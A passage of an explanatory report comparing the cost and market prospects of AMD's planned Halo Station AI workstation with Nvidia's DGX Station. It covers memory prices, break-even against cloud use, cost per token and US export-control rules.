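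Buyers without a contract pay much more. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) gives both kinds of price for February. A 128 GB module cost $2,100 to $2,400 under contract and $4,200 to $4,300 on the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate for immediate delivery. Sixteen of them make 2 TB:

contract: 16 × $2,100 to $2,400 = $33,600 to $38,400

spot: 16 × $4,200 to $4,300 = $67,200 to $68,800

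The $50,000 estimate falls between the two, so it might be realistic for a manufacturer with a good contract. However, the Halo Station would probably need eight 256 GB modules, which cost more per gigabyte. SHI's *256GB DDR5-6400 ECC RDIMM* gives a list price of $19,905 per module, or about $159,000 for eight. Dell's version costs more, at $24,399.79 in SHI's *DELL 256GB DDR5-6400 RDIMM 4RX4 1.1V*.

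List prices can be higher than what buyers pay, but an older retail price also suggests a cost of more than $50,000. In March 2025, before the shortage, OWC, an American seller of computer upgrades, charged $3,999 for a somewhat slower 256 GB module, or about $32,000 for eight. If their price has risen as much as the contract price of 64 GB modules, eight would now cost about $113,000.

Waiting until 2027 to buy may not save money. TrendForce expects the supply of server modules to grow by only 15 to 20% that year, far more slowly than shipments of the processors that use them. It also expects further price increases to fall mainly on customers without long-term agreements, who could include small workstation makers and owners who upgrade their own machines.

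### What a smaller memory saves

Models that fit on the cards run just as fast with 512 GB of system memory as with 2 TB. The processor keeps its full memory bandwidth if the maker installs the 512 GB as eight 64 GB modules, one on each channel. The table shows what the main parts would cost under different assumptions.

| System memory | Two cards at $20,000 | Four cards at $20,000 | Two cards at $96,870 | Four cards at $96,870 |
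|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GB at retail ($18,400) | $70,000 | $110,000 | $224,000 | $418,000 |
| 2 TB at the press estimate ($50,000) | $102,000 | $142,000 | $255,000 | $449,000 |
| 2 TB at list price ($159,000) | $211,000 | $251,000 | $365,000 | $558,000 |

The motherboard, drives, power supply, case and cooling might add $5,000. With cards at $20,000 each and 512 GB of memory, even the four-card machine would cost roughly $115,000 plus the manufacturer's margin. The price would reach "hundreds of thousands of dollars" if buyers had to pay list price for either the cards or 2 TB of memory.

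Choosing 512 GB of system memory saves at least $30,000 and rules out fairly little. The machine could still run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which needs about 200 GB of that memory for its lookup tables, and Kimi K2.6, which would need about 80 GB on a four-card machine. The owner would give up Kimi K3, which needs about 1 TB, and full fine-tuning of models with around 120 billion weights. There would also be less room to store the caches of waiting agents. Adding memory later could be expensive, because the small modules would already fill all eight channels and the owner would have to replace them.

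### What a DGX Station costs

Prices for the DGX Station have risen or spread out since spring 2026. TechRadar's *MSI (re)launches $85,000 Nvidia DGX Station workstation with the Nvidia GB300 Ultra* put MSI's version at $84,999.99. By late August, Newegg was asking $99,999 for it, according to 0dev's *MSI Launches $99,999 XpertStation WS300 AI Workstation with NVIDIA GB300*. That article is an anonymous repost and weak evidence by itself, but the price falls within the $90,000 to $115,000 range in VRLA Tech's *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300 vs Custom RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU Server* (2026). Ace Computers' *MSI XpertStation WS300* starts higher, at $136,349, and Dell sells its own version from $175,496.74.

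| Offer | One machine | Two linked machines |
|---|---|---|
| MSI, spring 2026 (TechRadar) | $85,000 | $170,000 |
| MSI, late August 2026 (0dev) | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| MSI, from Ace Computers | $136,000 | $273,000 |
| Dell, August 2026 | $175,000 | $351,000 |

All these machines have the same Nvidia chips, so the price differences must come from storage, service, timing and the sellers' margins. The final price may be negotiable. StorageReview describes buying a machine of this class as "a capital conversation with a sales team".

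Whether the Halo Station costs less than a DGX Station depends on the price of its cards. With 512 GB of system memory and $5,000 for the smaller parts, a two-card machine would cost less than a $100,000 DGX Station if each card cost less than about $32,000. A four-card machine would cost less than two linked DGX Stations at $200,000 if each card cost less than about $41,000. The manufacturer's margin would lower both limits. At the price Connection lists, four cards alone would cost more than two of Dell's machines.

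### The break-even calculation

Owning a workstation is cheaper than paying a cloud provider if:

(purchase price − resale value) ÷ years of use + electricity + upkeep < yearly cloud bill

The yearly cloud bill is either the number of tokens used times the price per token, or the hours of accelerator time times the hourly rent. That bill grows with use, while most of the cost of owning the machine stays the same however little the owner uses it.

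AMD has published a calculation of this kind for the small Ryzen AI Halo. Wccftech's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Leadership Tokens Value Tackles NVIDIA Spark* reports AMD's estimate that a developer can save up to $750 a month by moving work from the cloud to the $3,999 computer, which uses $16.20 of electricity a month. At that maximum, the computer pays for itself in about five and a half months. Someone who spends $100 a month on cloud models would need almost four years to recover the price.

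At the same $750 a month, a single developer would need almost 13 years to save $115,000, so the Halo Station looks better suited to a group. Over four years, the four-card machine would cost about $38,600 a year if it ran constantly, which four or five such developers could cover. That figure assumes no resale value, annual upkeep of 5% of the purchase price and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity accounts for about a tenth of the total.

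### How use changes the price of a token

Dividing the yearly cost by the tokens produced gives a price per token that a buyer can compare with a provider's. The table below uses the same assumptions for a $100,000 DGX Station and a $115,000 four-card Halo Station. "Light use" means the machine generates text for one person two hours a day, 250 days a year. "Constant use" means a full load day and night. The DGX Station's speeds come from StorageReview's short-prompt tests, while the Halo Station's are estimates.

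| Machine and model | Light use, per million output tokens | Constant use, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Station, MiniMax M2.7 | $87 | $0.21 (128 users) |
| DGX Station, GLM-5.2 | $465 | $7.30 (32 users) |
| Four-card Halo Station, GLM-5.2 | $185–240 | $1.10–3.30 (32 users) |

The same machine can produce MiniMax M2.7 tokens for $87 or 21 cents per million, a difference of about 400 times, depending on how many hours it runs and how many requests it batches together. A team therefore gains most by sending it many requests at once. Work that can wait until night, such as rewriting documents or testing code, is a good way to fill idle hours.

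Suppose a cloud provider charged $1 for a million output tokens and the million input tokens that go with them. (This is a round number, not a current price.) The light user of MiniMax M2.7 would pay the provider about $350 a year, while owning the DGX Station would cost $30,000. At full load, the cloud bill would be about $151,000, while owning the machine would cost $32,000. Owning would break even at about 32 billion output tokens a year, a fifth of what the machine can produce with 128 users.

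Running GLM-5.2 on the DGX Station is harder to justify because about half of the model sits in system memory. Even under constant load, owning would be cheaper only if the provider charged more than $7.30, and StorageReview's speeds for this model are best cases. The four-card Halo Station should do better because the whole model fits on its cards. At an illustrative cloud price of $4, it would break even at roughly 30 to 85% of capacity. The range is wide because nobody has measured the machine's speed with many users. At Connection's price for the cards, the upper estimate of the break-even price under constant load would rise from $3.30 to about $11.

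Providers charge for input as well as output, often at a lower rate for input they have already processed. StorageReview's short-prompt test used equal amounts of both, but coding agents process far more input than they generate output. In SemiAnalysis's recorded agent sessions, the median request had about 200 times as many input tokens as output tokens. Output prices alone would mislead a buyer planning such work, who should compare the full cloud bill, including discounts for repeated text, with the cost of a machine that can do the same job.

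### Renting an accelerator by the hour

A team can also rent an accelerator and run an open-weight model on it. This gives the team its own copy of the model and control over the software, without the purchase. The comparison is then simpler, because it depends on hours instead of tokens:

break-even hours per year = (yearly purchase cost + upkeep) ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity)

For the $100,000 DGX Station, the purchase and upkeep come to $30,000 a year and electricity to $0.24 an hour. If renting a comparable accelerator cost an illustrative $6 an hour, owning would break even at about 5,200 hours of use a year, or 14 hours a day. At $3 an hour, renting would be cheaper even if the team used the machine around the clock. At Dell's higher price, the same would be true even with rent at $6 an hour.

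| Hours of use per year | Cost per hour of owning a $100,000 DGX Station |
|---|---|
| 500 | $60.24 |
| 2,000 (a full-time working year) | $15.24 |
| 8,760 (constant) | $3.66 |

Renting an accelerator saves money only if someone turns it off when it isn't in use. A team that leaves one running all year to avoid setting it up again each morning pays for 8,760 hours, however few it uses. Reserved capacity is also billed whether or not the team uses it. StorageReview recommends comparing the cost of a DGX Station with what a team already pays for cluster time and cloud commitments, plus the cost of waiting for shared hardware.

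### Reasons other than cost

If an organisation can't send its data to a cloud provider, the cloud price is irrelevant. Its alternatives are another on-site machine or not using a large model at all, so it could reasonably accept a high cost per token. But it would have to provide the workstation's access controls, updates and backups itself.

AMD also promises work without "a cloud queue or shared tenancy". This matters most to developers who change and retest their work many times a day, since even a short wait interrupts them. However, a machine that is always available is also idle much of the time, which makes its tokens expensive. Sharing it across a team lowers that cost but can bring back the queue. StorageReview plans to try Brev, an Nvidia tool that helps teams share a workstation.

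A fixed cost suits work with agents, whose token use is hard to predict. An agent stuck in a loop overnight can run up a large cloud bill, but on an owned machine it wastes only a little electricity and some computing time. But the owner has already paid for the machine if the project ends early or turns out to need a smaller model.

Resale value is a serious risk. The MI350P may get fewer software improvements once AMD's next accelerator arrives, and second-hand MI350P workstations have no established market. If the four-card machine became obsolete after two years instead of four, its yearly cost under constant use would rise from about $38,600 to $67,400. Selling the machine for 30% of its price after four years would lower the yearly cost to about $30,000. The system memory could keep its value better than the cards if the shortage lasts, but a buyer who pays shortage prices will lose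 money on it when new factories bring prices down.

Another reason to keep paying for the cloud is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer the weights of their best models for download, so no workstation can run them. AMD argues only that much routine work doesn't need a frontier model. An owner might run simple or confidential tasks locally and send the hardest ones to a provider. In that case, the break-even calculation should count only the part of the cloud bill that the workstation would replace.

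Buyers can estimate that part before buying hardware by running their preferred open-weight model on a rented accelerator for a month. Using their own tasks, they could record how many tokens they use, how many requests run at once and how often they still need a stronger model. The Halo Station is not due until 2027, so there is time to do this before AMD announces a price.

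## How far AMD can challenge Nvidia in local AI computing

AMD has a fair chance of winning buyers who need more fast memory than a DGX Station has and who run popular models on standard software. Replacing Nvidia as the usual choice looks much harder, because the DGX Station is already on sale, Nvidia's software has a long head start, and some of the parts AMD showed in Berlin may be out of date by the time the Halo Station ships. US export rules will also largely keep the Halo Station out of China and complicate its sale in several other countries.

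### The two product ranges

StorageReview points out that the Halo Station gives AMD a rival for every level of Nvidia's local AI range. The two companies are closest at the small end of the range and furthest apart in the middle.

| Typical buyer | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Ryzen AI Halo: 128 GB for $3,999, or 192 GB from $7,299 | DGX Spark: 128 GB for about $4,700 |
| A professional with an ordinary workstation | Radeon AI PRO R9700 card: 32 GB | RTX PRO 6000 card: 96 GB |
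| A team or organisation | Halo Station: 288 or 576 GB on the accelerators, up to 2 TB of system memory, no price yet | DGX Station: 252 GB on the accelerator, 496 GB of system memory, $85,000 to $175,000 |

In June 2026, the Ryzen AI Halo cost $700 less than a DGX Spark with the same amount of memory, according to Khullar (2026), in *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*, gives an October starting price of $7,299 for the larger version, which has 50% more memory but costs 83% more. That is $38 per gigabyte, compared with $31 for the smaller version and about $37 for the DGX Spark at its June price.

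The graphics processor can use up to 160 GB of the 192 GB of memory, according to GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform*. A model with 300 billion parameters, the size AMD advertises, takes about 172 GB at a realistic 4.6 bits per weight, so it would need stronger compression to fit.

AMD's range is weakest in plug-in cards. A model that needs 70 GB of memory fits on one RTX PRO 6000 but requires at least three R9700 cards, which have to exchange data over PCIe. The MI350P has more memory than either, but its server cooling makes it hard to add to an ordinary workstation.

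Lilly also names Apple's Mac mini as a target of the Ryzen AI Halo, but the Mac mini competes with the small desktops rather than the Halo Station. For a team choosing a large machine, the main alternative to both stations is probably a workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 cards, which have 384 GB of memory in total.

### What is known about the market

Sales figures for local AI computers are scarce. AMD does not list them separately in its quarterly results, and the Halo Station has no sales to report. The analyst Ryan Shrout told GamesBeat that the market for local AI development was only just forming, so a second credible supplier matters more now than it would later. If he is right, current market shares would be a poor guide to who will lead in a few years.

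ASUS, HP and Lenovo agreed to sell systems with the processor family used in the newer Ryzen AI Halo. ASUS and HP also build DGX Stations, so working with Nvidia has not stopped them from working with AMD. But no company has publicly committed to building the Halo Station. A liquid-cooled tower that may cost over $100,000 is a much riskier product for a maker than a small desktop.

The data-centre business is far larger. This is how AMD's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 breaks down in 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026):

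| AMD business | Revenue | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $8.55 billion | +97% |
| Client, mainly PC processors | $2.95 billion | +7% |
| Gaming | $0.77 billion | −40% |
| Embedded | $1.11 billion | +29% |
| Total | $13.38 billion | +45% |

Data centres brought in 64% of AMD's revenue in its record quarter, up from 47% a year earlier, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD's data-centre revenue is still small next to Nvidia's, which had already reached $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and has grown since. AMD's AI revenue is smaller still, because its data-centre figure includes ordinary server processors.

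Customers would have to buy about 3,000 four-card Halo Stations a year, at $115,000 each, to add 1% to AMD's data-centre revenue at its current rate. AMD may still want the product, because developers who learn AMD's software on it could later choose AMD's servers. But if accelerators or engineers are in short supply, AMD will probably serve its large customers first.

AMD's recent deals with Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence that it can compete in workstations. In July, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic planned to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its accelerators and that OpenAI would start using its Helios racks in the fourth quarter. Both deals show that demanding buyers now trust AMD's hardware, but these buyers are getting complete racks of the newer MI455X and direct help from AMD's engineers. A small team with a Halo Station would have an older chip and depend mostly on published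 software.

### Which parts will still be current in 2027

A team that needs a machine now can buy a DGX Station, which MSI was shipping in August 2026. AMD has promised the Halo Station for 2027, which would be about four to sixteen months later. Successors to the Halo Station's main parts have already launched or are on the way.

| Part | Successor | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI350P | MI400 series, then MI500 and MI600 | July 2026, 2027 and 2028 |
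| Threadripper PRO 9995WX | Zen 6 Threadripper | Probably mid-2027 or later |
| Nvidia's GB300 in the DGX Station | Vera Rubin | AMD was already comparing its racks with it in July 2026 |

The MI350P is less outdated than it looks in the table. In its July announcement, AMD presented the MI455X as a chip for 72-accelerator racks and the MI430X as one for scientific computing. Neither would fit in an ordinary PCIe slot. The MI350P could therefore still be AMD's newest plug-in accelerator in 2027, although its design would be one or two generations old.

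The processor is more likely to look dated. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's Next-Gen Threadripper "Mustang Peak" Confirmed*, reports that AMD's documentation lists a Zen 6 Threadripper with PCIe 6 on a platform called TR6. AMD has given no release date, but Mujtaba estimates mid-2027 or later. If the Halo Station goes on sale early that year, its processor may be AMD's newest for a few months. If the launch slips to autumn, buyers may be able to get a faster processor elsewhere. TR6 will probably use a new socket, so an owner could not upgrade by replacing only the processor.

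PCIe 6 would help with one of the Halo Station's main weaknesses, because it doubles the speed of each lane. The two-card machine has an estimated ceiling of 20 tokens per second on GLM-5.2, mostly because it has to fetch experts from system memory over PCIe 5.0. With twice the link speed, the calculation becomes:

5.0 GB ÷ 220 GB/s + 38.2 GB ÷ 7,200 GB/s = 22.7 ms + 5.3 ms = 28 ms

The ceiling would rise to about 36 tokens per second, close to the DGX Station's 41. But both ends of the link must support the faster standard, and the MI350P supports only PCIe 5.0, so a new Threadripper would not bring this gain without a new card.

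AMD has shown only a prototype and calls its accelerators "Instinct-class", so the finished machine could use newer parts. Those would make the Halo Station more competitive but might delay it. Nvidia faces a similar choice, because the DGX Station uses Blackwell, which is no longer Nvidia's latest design. A desk-side Vera Rubin machine with more accelerator memory could erase much of the four-card Halo Station's lead.

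Newer chips could also weaken the case for buying any workstation. AMD claims that the MI455X processes up to 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Flash. AMD partly calculated this figure, and real gains may be much smaller. But even a fraction of that gain would let cloud providers lower their prices, and owning a workstation would then pay off only with heavier use.

### Where AMD could sell it

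The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips and computers that contain them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the rules have used three tests since 2023: a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. AMD markets the MI350P for data centres, so its total performance alone is enough to bring it under the rules.

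Officials call the measure "total processing performance", or TPP. For a chip's published peak speed without sparsity, the formula is:

TPP = TFLOPS × bits per number

AMD's specifications give these scores for one MI350P:

| Number format | Peak speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,150 TFLOPS | 18,400 |
| 8-bit | 2,300 TFLOPS | 18,400 |
| 6-bit | 4,600 TFLOPS | 27,600 |
| 4-bit | 4,600 TFLOPS | 18,400 |

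The MI350P exceeds the basic threshold for data-centre chips, 4,800, in all four formats. Its 6-bit score is the highest because the chip handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones. The rules normally count a chip's highest score, so the relevant figure is probably 27,600 rather than the 18,400 it scores in most formats.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exporting some chips to China. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, previously refused almost all license applications. It now considers an application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI350P meets the bandwidth limit at 4,000 GB/s, but its TPP at 6-bit precision is too high. The DGX Station's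 B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 60,000 at 4-bit precision and a bandwidth of 7,100 GB/s.

AMD could perhaps get the MI350P past the performance test by slowing down its 6-bit arithmetic, but the January policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, and AMD announced the card in May. This condition appears in the rule's summary and not in the amended regulation, but Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) treats it as part of the rule. AMD would therefore probably be refused permission to export a Halo Station to China.

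Even eligible chips can be exported to China only under demanding conditions. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, and for each product, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A large chip supplier can meet these conditions more easily than a workstation maker with a few orders.

The policy does allow the bureau to license large sales of older chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that the bureau approved for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records list the chips as not yet shipped. The approvals suggest that the government can be flexible, but they don't change the criteria for the MI350P.

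In November, the bureau added restrictions for other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th and formally ended the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds five more. For a Halo Station with MI350P cards, the position in December 2026 is roughly as follows:

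| Destination | Export licence |
|---|---|
| United States | Not needed |
| Most of Europe, Japan, Canada | Not needed for most buyers |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Needed, except for companies with US headquarters if the seller meets reporting rules |
| Countries on the US lists for national-security or missile concerns | Generally needed |
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Needed, and the bureau will normally refuse |

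Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May confirms that sellers also need a licence if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the goods are going. A seller would need one to supply the German branch of a Chinese company, but not to supply other German buyers.

The November rule also covers data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. This is unlikely to affect workstation owners, because the limit is a combined TPP of 12 million and a four-card Halo Station has a TPP of 110,400. Linked data centres would need 109 such machines to exceed the limit.

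These rules reduce the market for both AMD and Nvidia without clearly favoring either, because both workstations far exceed the basic threshold. The rules can change quickly and may be different by the time the Halo Station goes on sale in 2027.

### Why AMD could win buyers

AMD's best argument may turn out to be the price of fast memory. In a footnote to its July announcement, AMD estimates the price of a server with eight MI350P cards at $327,238. It compares this with a list price of $265,928 for a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Dividing each price by the accelerator memory gives a rough comparison:

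| Machine | Accelerator memory | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight MI350P cards | 1,152 GB | $284 |
| Server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards | 768 GB | $346 |
| DGX Station at $100,000 | 252 GB | $397 |

The first price is AMD's own estimate. It implies that an MI350P costs less than $41,000, because that figure is an eighth of the server's price and includes a share of the processors, memory and case. The reseller Connection lists one card for more than twice as much. If the other parts make up a fifth of the server's price, each card costs about $33,000. Although a workstation spreads the cost of its other parts over fewer cards, a two-card Halo Station with 512 GB of system memory would then cost about as much as a $100,000 DGX Station, before the manufacturer's margin.

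AMD also claims that the MI350P produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per dollar as "the competition". The test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 8 bits, which fits on a single card, so it didn't measure how well several cards work together. AMD tested nine levels of demand and quoted the highest ratio. The claim supports using the Halo Station to run separate copies of a medium-sized model, but it adds little support for Huynh's argument about trillion-parameter models.

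The four-card version has an advantage for models with roughly 260 to 515 GB of weights, which include several of the best open-weight models. Buyers who want to run one of these for a team have a practical reason to choose AMD, even if its software is less efficient.

The software gap may also narrow before the launch. AMD and Anthropic are working together to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up the development of ROCm and tune programs for Instinct accelerators. AI tools that write and test kernels could help AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD has more kernels still to write. But AMD's announcement emphasises the MI455X, whose different instruction set limits how much of that work would carry over to the MI350P.

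### Why Nvidia may keep most of them

Customers can already buy Nvidia's DGX Station, and reviewers have tested it. Prospective Halo Station buyers have only specifications and estimates, which leaves a lot of uncertainty for such an expensive purchase. Some teams that might have preferred AMD will already own a DGX Station by the time they can order a Halo Station.

Shrout is optimistic about AMD's small desktop but doubts that good benchmark results will be enough. He told GamesBeat that it is harder to perform well across a wide range of models as new ones appear almost every week, and that CUDA has a long head start in this kind of support. A large cloud company can assign engineers to fix a problem like the slow attention kernel for Kimi K2.5, but a small team usually has to wait for an update.

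AMD also has little to offer developers who write kernels for Nvidia's data-centre chips, who are the DGX Station's most natural buyers. It could appeal in the same way to developers who target its own MI350X and MI355X servers, but that group is smaller and excludes anyone preparing software for the MI455X.

AMD's ability to challenge Nvidia also depends on which version its partners sell. The two-card version would have to win buyers on price or x86 compatibility. The four-card version has a much clearer advantage, but Huynh promised only a "path" to it. If the first machines on sale have two cards, most buyers who can use Nvidia's software will have little reason to switch.
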